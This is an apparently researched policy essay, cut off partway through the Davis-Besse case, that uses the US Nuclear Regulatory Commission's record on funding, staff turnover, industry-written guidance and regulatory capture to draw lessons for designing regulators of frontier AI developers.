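# What the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record teaches about staffing and funding AI regulators

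## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulatory capture and the AI bodies compared with it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power in the United States. It opened in 1975, and for most of its history critics have accused it both of being too lenient with the companies it oversees and of regulating them too heavily. The NRC gets most of its budget from those companies, accepts safety guidance written by their trade body, exchanges staff with them and takes direction from political appointees. Governments now setting up bodies to test or regulate frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same choices about funding, staffing and rules.

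### What the NRC does, and why Congress created it

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC license. A company applies, the agency's engineers review the design and the site, a standing panel of experts called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives its own view, and the commission holds a hearing (in writing since 2024). The agency also licenses the people who operate reactors, and it lists safety research, rulemaking and the investigation of incidents among its other tasks. Four regional offices inspect plants and enforce the rules. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which melted about half of a reactor's core, the agency began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant. It also issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders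 and colleagues, 2026). The license holder still has primary responsibility for safety, as the NRC stresses. The agency mostly checks work that the company has done, so it relies heavily on what the company tells it.

Five commissioners lead the NRC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. They serve staggered five-year terms. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) reports that the agency had a career staff of roughly 2,800 at the start of 2025 and that more than 500 left during that year. According to the NRC's *Commission Direction-Setting and Policymaking Activities*, staff write an issue paper, the commissioners decide by majority vote, and a memorandum then gives the staff instructions and due dates.

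GAO's *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* called the NRC's first five years complacent, partly because the commissioners had never settled what their own job was. President Carter's remedy, set out in messages reprinted in the U.S. Code, left policy and rules with the full commission, made the chairman answerable for the staff, and gave daily management to an executive director. Anyone trying to influence the NRC can therefore press the engineers who frame the options or the five commissioners who vote on them.

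Congress created the agency to end a conflict of interest. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and gave one body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the job of both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth, and by the 1960s a growing number of critics thought its rules too weak, as the agency's successor recounts in the NRC's *Our History*. One episode from 1956 shows the problem. The AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking of Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, although his agency had not finished its safety review. The AEC then granted the construction permit, even though its own expert committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. (Two of its 103 fuel assemblies later melted. No radiation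 escaped.)

The industry also had complaints. Longstreth and colleagues describe a licensing and inspection caseload that grew sixfold in the 1960s while the staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction license rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Supporters and critics of nuclear power eventually agreed to separate regulation from promotion. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened on January 19, 1975. Promotion went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

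The law gave the NRC a new mandate, but four of its first five commissioners had experience at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). After Three Mile Island, the commission of inquiry that Carter appointed still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top."

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Stigler reasoned that industries seek regulation because the state has a power to coerce that no company has. An industry could use its influence to get cash from the state, but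 new firms would enter to share it, so the industry will usually prefer that the state keep new firms out. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in one new trunk airline since 1938. The public rarely stops such bargains because consumers are many, scattered and poorly informed, while producers are few and can organize, an argument that ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson.

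Stigler tested his theory of regulatory capture on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This result fits poorly with a general law of capture, because the regulated industry was trucking and the railroads were among the winners. An essay in ProMarket lists Stigler's phrase "as a rule" first among his article's five core weaknesses.

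A deeper problem is inferring who was responsible for a regulation from who gained by it. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must define the public interest in a way that could be shown to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They must also provide evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

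A company's gain from a regulator's decision doesn't show that the regulator has been captured. Suppose a nuclear company asks to take a backup pump apart for inspection every two years instead of every year, which would save it money, and the regulator agrees. If the regulator's engineers had already found that workers damage more pumps in these inspections than they find broken, the decision benefits the public as well as the company. It would be capture if the engineers had found that the inspections catch more broken pumps than they damage, and the agency gave way after the company persuaded a senator to threaten the agency's budget.

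Stating the public interest is usually the hardest of the three demands. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed. For the NRC, that standard changed in 2024, when the ADVANCE Act required the agency's mission to include not "unnecessarily" limiting nuclear energy. A decision that looked like a favor to industry in 2020 might now be what the law requires.

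Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence harms the public but regulation still leaves people better off than no regulation would. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies use their influence to weaken rules or enforcement. Stigler mostly ignored this form and focused on companies such as airlines that wanted a regulator to keep rivals out.

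### Four routes, and the separate matter of politicians

Industry can influence a regulator through money, people, information or appointments. Companies can gain influence through money when their payments help fund the agency or when they can get a legislature to restrict its budget. They can gain it through people because of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates. An official may be lenient with a future employer, or may have come to see problems the way the industry does. Carpenter and Moss count the latter as "cultural capture" and hold it to the same standard of proof as any other kind of capture.

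Information is the least visible route to capture, because nobody has to break a rule or change jobs. A company nearly always knows more about its own technology than the regulator does (an information asymmetry), and it can use that advantage when it supplies data or drafts guidance. Appointments are another route, which an industry uses when it lobbies over who leads the agency. Closing one route leaves the others open, so an agency funded entirely by taxes can still depend on the industry for all its data.

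Political control differs from capture in that a president, minister or legislator directs the regulator, which may or may not favor the industry. Geiger's history of the commission has examples of both. Ronald Reagan changed the NRC's chairman in 1981, which observers read as a reaction to slow reactor licensing. Barack Obama changed the chairman in 2009, which many saw as a step towards ending the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository, a project the industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation through elected politicians fits their definition of capture less well than deregulation by an agency acting on its own, because voters have had a say in it. Political control and capture also need different remedies, since a cooling-off period, which bars officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave, doesn't restrain a president, and a law against firing commissioners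 without cause doesn't reduce an agency's dependence on company data.

In practice, capture can be hard to distinguish from successful lobbying. In 1998 the head of the nuclear industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, complained to a Senate subcommittee about two decades of failed reform at the NRC. Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. By 2000 the NRC had a new inspection system, which graded problems by their importance for safety. The industry clearly applied pressure and liked the new policy, but the harm to the public that the Carpenter and Moss test requires is missing. A former director of the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, also praised the new system. The case for calling this capture rather than successful lobbying is therefore weak.

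### The charge that the NRC is too cautious

Many critics think the NRC is too strict with the nuclear industry rather than captured by it. President Trump made their case in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), an executive order issued that May. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of the reactors the NRC has authorized since then, two have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the agency, which he said guards against "the most remote risks" without weighing the downsides of its caution, including pollution from the power plants that run instead. He also objected to its hourly fees, which he said reward slow reviews.

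His main scientific objection was to the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of harm. On that basis, the NRC has required plants to keep doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. The agency conceded in 2021 that "it is generally impossible" to tell whether very low doses cause any extra disease, but it kept the assumption. Experts still disagree about whether the assumption is correct.

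Evidence supports the charge that the NRC is overcautious. In a 1994 study by the consultants Towers Perrin, 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. Utilities paid for that study, so it should be discounted somewhat, but a year later the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors had no clear idea of how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety. The builders of the two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, needed 180 design changes, and each one required a license amendment.

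The reactor count is much weaker evidence. Orders for new plants had largely stopped before Three Mile Island. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, and the NRC had enlarged its staff by about a third to handle the work. Then recession and cheap shale gas undercut the economic case for new reactors, and the Fukushima accident in 2011 revived public fear. Some critics also thought the agency was too lenient. In 1997 Congress's auditors faulted it for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the NRC looked "both captured and capricious" to Congress in those years. An agency can be both fussy about paperwork and lenient about a failing plant, so evidence for one charge does not refute the other.

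The diagnosis matters to anyone designing a new regulator because capture and overcaution call for different remedies. Preventing capture requires funds that companies cannot withhold, engineers who can check a company's claims without its help, and limits on the jobs officials may take next. Preventing overcaution requires deadlines, numerical safety thresholds and a legal duty to count benefits. Trump ordered the NRC to make a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, with fee caps to enforce the deadline, and to cut staff outside areas such as licensing. These remedies can undercut each other. An agency with a hard deadline and too few engineers will rely more on the applicant's own analysis or cheat on the deadline. Longstreth and colleagues note that short-staffed agencies elsewhere have met deadlines by delaying the official start of the review period.

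People who want faster licensing and people who worry mainly about capture disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Longstreth and colleagues, who want faster licensing, recommend more expert staff and a budget funded by general taxation instead of fees. Someone worried mainly about capture could support both recommendations.

### The AI bodies

Two of the bodies in the comparison, CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can test an AI model only if its developer agrees, and neither can force a company to hold back a release. CAISSI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and was later called CAISI. AISI is the British government's testing and research body.

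The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It has legal powers, backed by fines, to demand information and evaluate models. But a developer does not need a license from it before releasing a model, whereas a reactor cannot start without one from the NRC.

The remaining candidates are proposals. One is an industry-funded standards body, a kind of self-regulatory organization that developers would pay for and run, usually under a government agency, to set rules for its members. Its power over developers that didn't join would depend on the law. Bills in Congress would create federal agencies with binding powers over frontier developers, but none has become law.

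For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews which kind of capture the designers of such bodies should worry about. Most interviewees feared corrosive capture, which leads to weak rules or none at all. Public debate had mostly followed Stigler, focusing on large developers seeking strict rules to shut out small rivals. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies were using agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers take up. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, but they were speaking in early 2024, when there was little AI regulation to capture.

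CAISI and AISI still make no licensing decisions for a company to influence, but a company can try to influence what they test, how long they have to test it and what they publish. It can also decline to be tested, an option no nuclear utility has with the NRC.

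## How the NRC is funded by the companies it regulates

For fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) planned to collect about $819 million of its $971.5 million budget from the companies and institutions it licenses. Congress decides how much the NRC may spend (its appropriation), and the licensees must cover most of that amount whether or not they like what the agency does with it. This makes the fees a harder route to regulatory capture than they may appear, because an industry that wants to use money to put pressure on the NRC has to go through Congress.

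### How Congress came to charge the industry

Federal agencies have had the power to charge for their services since 1952. In 1990, while trying to reduce the federal deficit, Congress required the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its budget through fees. It lowered the share to 90 percent in the 2000s, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC fees must change to enable innovation, says panel*. Fairness was one argument for the change. In a letter to the Senate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) had supported removing part of its budget from the fees, because companies were paying for work that the agency could not trace to any of them.

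U.S. Congress' *Public Law 115–439* (2019), the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), replaced the fixed percentage with the current formula, which has applied since fiscal 2021. The NRC subtracts a list of excluded activities from its whole budget and recovers through fees as much of the rest as is practicable. The list includes homeland security work, university research and, until the end of 2030, the cost of developing rules for advanced reactors. It also includes any "fee relief activity" the commission chooses, such as excusing nonprofit universities from fees.

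NEIMA also caps the annual fee that the owner of a working reactor pays, as far as practicable, at the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation. The commission can lift this cap for one year if it tells Congress in writing that the cap may compromise safety or security. Congress also capped the agency's overhead, and since fiscal 2025 that cap has been 28 percent of the budget the agency requests. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act gave developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly rate, which took effect in October 2025.

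### The 2026 bill, step by step

Each year's fees come out of a calculation that begins with the appropriation and ends with whatever existing license holders still have to cover.

| Step | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Congress appropriates the budget | $971.5 million |
| The NRC takes off excluded activities | −$152.6 million |
| Fees must recover the rest, after a small adjustment for late payments | $818.8 million |
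| Service fees, mostly hourly charges, bring in an estimated | −$188.2 million |
| Annual fees must cover what remains | $630.6 million |
| Power reactors' share of the annual fees | $527.6 million |
| Fee for each of 95 reactors | $5.554 million |

Service fees pay for work that the NRC does for one company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. The agency divided $788.9 million in salaries, support and overhead by the 2.34 million hours that its staff would spend directly on regulatory work, which gave an hourly rate of $337. The rate was $19 higher than the year before, even though the costs had fallen. The agency expected to have about 121 fewer people doing this work, mostly because of resignations, so it spread its overhead over fewer hours.

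Developers of advanced reactors pay the NRC $154 an hour. This rate covers only the salaries and benefits of the NRC reactor staff who do the work, and taxpayers cover the overhead.

Annual fees pay for everything else, including rulemaking, guidance and most research. The NRC splits the reactors' share equally, so a plant it fined last year owes the same $5.554 million as a plant with a clean record. Each reactor owes another $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and closed plants. The main fee was almost $1 million below NEIMA's cap for the year, which was $6.537 million.

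A utility angered by an expensive safety order would struggle to hurt the NRC financially. It can't negotiate its annual fee, which the agency sets by rule. It could withdraw an application, which would reduce service fees, but annual fees would then rise to fill the gap. In 2026, estimated service fees fell by $17.2 million for ordinary reasons, including faster license renewals and the completion of a large design review, and this helped push up the annual fee for every reactor. Refusing to pay wouldn't work either, because the NRC has debt collection procedures and raises everyone's annual fees to cover the invoices it expects to go unpaid that year.

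A company's only sure way to stop paying the fee is to close its reactor. The remaining plants would then owe more, and by the 2026 figures about 15 of the 95 reactors would have to close before the fee reached NEIMA's cap. The NRC could have trouble covering its costs if the industry shrank that much, but no utility would close a profitable plant in protest.

This arithmetic also weakens President Trump's complaint that hourly fees reward slow reviews. An extra hour billed to an applicant lowers what other companies owe in annual fees, but it doesn't let the agency spend more than Congress has appropriated. A backlog might help the NRC argue for a bigger budget the following year, but that's a much weaker incentive than being paid by the hour.

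### The budget threat of 1998

Unlike a utility, Congress can threaten the NRC's budget. Senator Pete Domenici did so in 1998, when he chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the agency's appropriation. In a Harvard speech the previous October, he had promised to find out what had gone wrong with nuclear power and how to fix it. He thought overregulation was part of the problem. Southwest Research and Information Center's *A Brighter Tomorrow* (2005), a hostile review of his later book, reports that one of his examples of overregulation was a uranium enrichment plant whose application the NRC had considered for seven years without granting a license.

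At the start of June, the agency learned of his subcommittee's proposal. In *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Shirley Jackson (1998) warned that it would eliminate more than 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff. The cuts would include more than 500 people who oversaw power plants, nearly 40 percent of those responsible for reactor safety. The subcommittee's draft report had compared the NRC's spending on reactor oversight with that of France and Japan combined. Jackson answered that France had one public utility running three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs.

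Congress never made the full cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1999* records that on June 18 the Senate voted 98 to 1 for a $21.4 billion energy and water bill. The NRC's share was $470.8 million, 3.6 percent less than the president had requested. The House bill provided slightly less. In late July Jackson wrote to Domenici that the agency had begun cutting back reactor inspections and some safety research, and that under the Senate bill it would have to eliminate about 170 jobs by the end of fiscal 2000. She called the two bills a "catalyst" for a revised approach to regulation.

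The agency suspended its old method of grading plants that October. In 2000, after trials at eight reactors, it introduced the new inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process.

Was this capture by way of Congress? David Lochbaum, who ran the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, certainly talked as if it was. San Onofre Safety's *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012), a campaign group's page, quotes him on June 4, 1998, when the Senate Appropriations Committee took up the proposal: "That's the day the NRC even stopped pretending to be an aggressive regulator." (He put the threatened budget cut at 40 percent, which may be a confusion with the share of reactor safety staff.)

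Decent evidence supports his view. Jackson's first impression was that many points in the subcommittee's report were "longstanding nuclear power industry issues". Joe Colvin, the head of the industry's trade body, also urged Congress to use its control of the money by authorizing the NRC's budget one year at a time until the agency's reforms satisfied the committee, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*. The companies had a direct financial interest. They were paying for nearly the whole budget at the time, so they saved almost every dollar that Congress cut. The NRC began trimming inspections well before the new inspection system was ready.

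The other reading is that Domenici sped up an overdue reform. The NRC had adopted a policy in 1995 of using risk estimates to decide what mattered, and had written the same aim into its strategic plan in 1997. But in practice, after a scandal over rule-breaking at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, it enforced every requirement strictly, and its own inspector general complained in 1997 that this drew attention to matters of little importance for safety, as Longstreth and colleagues recount.

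The agency also took this view in public. In Senate testimony on July 30, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) credited its critics with a "useful impetus". A year later, it said congressional interest had accelerated and expanded work already under way (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1999). These statements are weaker evidence because an agency has good reason to be gracious to the people who set its budget. Lochbaum is more credible because he condemned the threat but still praised the inspection system that resulted from it.

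The outcome still doesn't look much like capture, but the method is worrying because Domenici's threat would have worked about as well for a bad reform. Jackson also expected that if Congress carried out the threat in full, the NRC would have no resources left for the sensible reforms Domenici wanted. Staffing kept falling, from 2,985 in fiscal 1998 to a requested 2,810 in fiscal 2000, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999).

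### What hourly billing does to newcomers

Compulsory fees protect the NRC from angry license holders, but hourly billing causes problems, mostly for companies with new designs. NuScale's application for the first small modular reactor that the NRC reviewed ran to about 12,000 pages, with more than 2 million pages of supporting information. NRC staff spent over 250,000 hours on it, and NuScale paid around $70 million in fees, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* (2021). 250,000 hours would cost about $84 million at the 2026 rate, or a little under $40 million at the reduced rate.

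A first applicant's fees partly pay for the NRC to learn about an unfamiliar technology, and later applicants can use that knowledge. The company must also pay before it has anything to sell. By 2021, before its formal review had started, Kairos Power had spent about $2 million on NRC fees for a demonstration reactor that would never earn revenue.

Not all developers wanted free reviews. Oklo had paid the NRC $1 million in a year, but its co-founder Caroline Cochran still thought applicants should have "skin in the game", because otherwise companies might file frivolous applications for publicity and use up the staff's time.

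Hourly fees also arrive too late to pay for preparation. The NRC needs engineers who understand a salt-cooled reactor before anyone applies to build one, but it has no applicant to bill while it trains them. Two former commissioners, Jeffrey Merrifield and Stephen Burns, warned in 2021 that without more public money the agency couldn't do enough independent research. Annual fees can pay for some of this work, but then owners of existing reactors pay to help the NRC license their future competitors. NEIMA's exclusion for advanced reactor rules avoids this problem on a small scale. It was worth $19.2 million in fiscal 2026, about 2 percent of the budget, down from $23.8 million the year before.

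This matters more for regulatory capture than the size of any company's bill, because a regulator that hasn't done its own research has to rely on the applicant's.

The Trump administration responded to unpredictable bills by capping them. Since October 1, 2026, each type of application has had a maximum service fee, and the NRC sets a lower one when a particular application looks simpler. The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure", which means a substantial delay or significant extra work that a diligent company could have prevented and the NRC didn't cause. If a review exceeds its cap for any other reason, neither the applicant nor other license holders pay the excess. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the proposal as a way to "cultivate accountability internally" and lower barriers for new technologies, according to Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal*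 (2026).

Some of the strongest objections came from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear think tank. Its *Public Comment on NRC's Fee Schedules* (2026) argued that no statute authorizes caps on service fees and that Congress had provided no money to cover costs above them. Federal employees face penalties for spending money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so the Alliance expected staff to avoid work that might exceed a cap, perhaps by rejecting a difficult application. It also expected the NRC and applicants to waste effort blaming each other for delays, because the bill now depends on who caused them.

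The NRC disagreed. It expects the caps to make staff look for the important safety issues early and thinks overruns are unlikely. It also points out that, even if overruns do happen, NEIMA requires full recovery only as far as practicable and lets the commission exclude some activities from fees.

That reply addresses who pays, but it doesn't add staff time. An advantage of the old system was that the applicant paid for every additional hour a reviewer spent on a doubtful design, so the agency could be thorough with one company at no cost to itself. Now, once a review passes its cap, the agency has to cover any further hours from a fixed budget, which gives managers a reason to stop asking questions. The caps are only two months old, so it isn't yet known whether managers will do so.

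### Who pays and who sets the amount

The NRC's history suggests that who sets a regulator's budget matters more than who pays for it. Companies paid for nearly all of the NRC in 1998 but gained no direct control over it by doing so, while a draft from Domenici's subcommittee got the agency's attention within days. Funding the NRC from general taxation, as both Longstreth and colleagues and the Alliance would prefer, wouldn't have protected it from him. World Nuclear News reported that Alex Gilbert, who led the Alliance's 2021 study of NRC fees, said the appropriation itself would probably not change much under public funding.

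The best objection is that the two questions aren't separate, because companies that have to pay for a regulator will lobby the legislature for a smaller one and so influence the amount. Some of the evidence supports this. Several public comments on the 2026 fees complained about the overall size of the NRC's budget, and several asked the agency to use unspent money from earlier years to reduce its annual fees. Congress took such concerns seriously enough to put a fee cap and an overhead ceiling into NEIMA. More recently, in the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), one senator welcomed the staff and money that the NRC would save by revising its reactor inspection program.

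The NRC's fees are too small for lowering them to be the industry's main interest. If Congress cut the agency's budget by a tenth and passed the whole saving on to power reactors, each reactor would save about $1 million a year, roughly what a large reactor earns in a day selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour. A utility has far more to gain from avoiding a week's shutdown or getting a license renewed on time than from a smaller fee, so it would still want to influence the NRC even if taxpayers covered the entire budget.

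The companies that pay the NRC's fees do not always want a smaller agency. By 2010, when companies were paying about 90 percent of the bill, the NRC's budget had passed $1 billion, up from $669 million five years earlier, because utilities were planning new reactors that the agency had to review. The budget shrank after the mid-2010s as plants closed and applications dwindled. Start-ups such as Oklo and Kairos had the strongest reason to resent the fees, and they asked for taxpayers to take over some of the cost, which the ADVANCE Act has partly done. The Alliance wants the NRC to be publicly and fully funded, but concedes that both are very hard to achieve while federal budgets are tight. Fees at least give a legislature one less reason to cut spending on safety.

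The objection does justify some care over who gets the savings from a budget cut. If the savings go straight back to the regulated companies, the companies have an incentive, even if a modest one, to ask for cuts. A legislature could weaken that incentive by fixing the fee in advance and sending any surplus to the treasury.

Someone designing a fee for AI developers could copy the NRC's compulsory charges without much fear that a company would withhold payment to punish a decision. It would be harder to stop a single committee from threatening to cut the total. Appropriating money for several years at a time would help, as would requiring a published assessment of the effect on safety before any deep cut. But a legislature that can't threaten an agency's budget has fewer ways to hurry a reform that the agency keeps putting off. The NRC had been talking about risk-based inspection for years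 before Domenici's threat of budget cuts pushed it to finish the change.

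## Safety guidance and evidence supplied by the nuclear industry

The NRC depends on nuclear companies for much of what it knows about their plants, and it often accepts guidance written by their trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). Neither practice necessarily causes problems. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, NRC engineers had an industry guide corrected several times before they accepted it. But in 2001, the agency let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio keep running, partly because its owner made false claims about past inspections.

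### How an industry draft becomes official guidance

An NRC rule or order often states a result, such as keeping the reactor core cool, and leaves the method to the plant's owner. Owners want to know in advance which methods the agency will accept, so the NRC can write a guide itself or endorse one the industry has drafted.

When the industry drafts the guidance, NEI sets up a task force and sends the task force's text to the NRC. NRC staff discuss the text with NEI in public meetings and publish a draft of their own position, listing the parts they don't accept. The public typically has 30 days to comment. NEI then revises its text, and the staff publish a final position that endorses the guide, often with exceptions, additions or clarifications. Each owner sends the NRC a plan for its plant, and the plan usually follows the guide.

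Plants must comply with the NRC's rules and orders, and the guidance it endorses offers one optional way to do so. Owners may use another method if the NRC approves it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC finalizes guidance for post-Fukushima requirements*, but most prefer one that the agency has already accepted. Keeping the guidance optional also helps the NRC, which must usually justify new requirements for an existing plant, known as backfitting, by weighing their costs and benefits. Optional guidance doesn't count as backfitting.

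Federal policy also favors private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. This saves the government the cost of drafting, spares companies from meeting two sets of standards, and draws on the knowledge of engineers who work with the equipment. The NRC's rules, for example, incorporate the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for pressure vessels. But under the White House's instructions to agencies, a consensus body should be open, balance competing interests and hear appeals. NEI represents the nuclear industry, so a guide it writes for its members has the practical advantages of a private standard but lacks that balance of interests.

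### NEI 12-06, the guide to portable emergency equipment

The Fukushima tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the plant's reactors, and three of them melted down. An NRC task force recommended changes for American plants in July 2011. That December, before the agency had ordered anything, NEI proposed a program called FLEX, under which plants would keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment for use in any emergency.

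The NRC's order of March 12, 2012 required every plant to be able to cool its reactor cores and spent fuel, and to keep its containment buildings working, if all the reactors on the site lost power at once. Plants would first use their installed equipment, then portable equipment stored on the site, and finally supplies from elsewhere that could keep them going indefinitely. The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2017) acknowledges that "stakeholder input" led the agency to take a different approach from the one its task force had in mind. So the industry helped to shape the requirement as well as the instructions for meeting it. This was agenda-setting, the kind of influence that AI policy experts most often described to Wei, Ezell and colleagues.

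The drafting went quickly. A task force on loss of power wrote the guide with help from groups of reactor owners, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012). NEI sent the NRC two drafts in May, and the staff published their exceptions and clarifications on May 31. NEI wrote many of these into its July draft and many of the rest into its August draft. The NRC endorsed the guide on August 29, less than six months after the order. The agency had held 12 public meetings since December, but its draft position drew only seven comments, according to the NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012).

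The NRC's final endorsement contained few disagreements because NEI had already revised its drafts to address most of the NRC's objections. Someone who read only the final documents might think that the NRC had signed whatever the industry sent it. A reader would need to compare the successive drafts to judge how much influence each side had.

The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2016), which endorsed a later version of the guide, shows the exceptions more clearly. That version included a method for checking that workers could carry out emergency tasks in time. The NRC staff accepted the method as a test of whether a task was feasible, but not of whether workers would perform it reliably. They also said plants should be able to spray at least 200 gallons of water a minute per reactor into a spent fuel pool, unless the pool couldn't drain or the owner had shown that the pool would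 survive an earthquake. NEI added this provision to the next version of the guide.

The staff declined to endorse an unfinished method for plants facing earthquakes more than twice as strong as the strongest in which they were designed to shut down safely. They took no position on a clause that copied the wording of a proposed rule, because the commissioners hadn't yet voted on the rule. They also said that endorsing the guide did not mean endorsing the documents it cited, so NEI couldn't get an unreviewed study approved by citing it.

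A larger weakness of the 2012 version was that plants designed their FLEX strategies around the floods and earthquakes assumed in their original designs, although the tsunami at Fukushima had been much higher than that plant's designers allowed for. The NRC had separately told owners to recalculate these hazards. In their FLEX plans, due by February 2013, owners typically said they had not accounted for the recalculated hazards because the work wasn't finished. The commissioners did not confirm until March 2015 that plants had to take the new flood figures into account, and they left this requirement out of the final rule in 2019.

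This gap is poor evidence of regulatory capture, because NEI didn't hide it and the NRC chose to run the two projects in parallel so that plants wouldn't have to wait for the hazard studies. But owners spent three years planning around figures that everyone knew might be out of date, and starting again would by then have been expensive.

The Union of Concerned Scientists raised a related objection in early 2012, that utilities were buying FLEX equipment before the NRC had decided what standards it should meet, and that these purchases would make it harder for the agency to demand anything better. Defenders of FLEX could answer that nobody can predict the next disaster, that portable equipment is useful in many kinds of disaster, and that plants vary too much for a single design. They could also say that FLEX saved time, because plants had an accepted method more than three years before the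 NRC published its proposed rule on the subject in November 2015.

The guide also set limits that inspectors could check. For instance, a plant could leave a spare pump out of service for up to 90 days, but only 45 if its remaining equipment wasn't protected from every natural hazard. Overall, FLEX looks more like successful cooperation than regulatory capture, although the industry's early proposal narrowed the choices the NRC seriously considered.

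Endorsement didn't settle every question about what the guide meant. One *FLEX Guidance Inquiry Form* (2012) contains a proposed answer telling a plant that its question went into more detail than the guide was meant to cover. The box for NRC review was marked "Not Necessary". Skipping review was probably right in this case, but a regulator should decide for itself which questions it needs to see, because a series of small interpretations can change what a guide requires.

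### What FirstEnergy told the NRC about Davis-Besse

Sullivan's ProPublica article *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Help With the Fine Print* opens with the Davis-Besse plant, which illustrates a different problem from industry-drafted guidance. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, was supplying the facts the NRC would use to decide whether the reactor could keep running.

The reactor sat in a steel vessel with a lid six inches thick. Metal tubes called nozzles passed through the lid and held the machinery that moved the control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can eat into carbon steel if it leaks. In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles of this type. Such a crack could let a nozzle break off and shoot out of the lid, and the reactor would then lose cooling water through the hole.

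Twelve reactors had such cracks or were highly susceptible to them. That August, the NRC asked their owners to inspect the nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspecting a reactor meant shutting it down. The owners of ten reactors agreed to the date. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when it had already planned to shut Davis-Besse down for refueling. Its staff estimated that an outage starting in January would last 45 days instead of 34 and require the company to spend more on replacement power, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) with FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary.

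NRC staff were skeptical at first. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, reports that in mid-September the staff concluded Davis-Besse did not meet four of the five safety principles they were using. On November 21 the commissioners received a draft order to shut the plant down. The NRC had issued only one such order to an operating plant before, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

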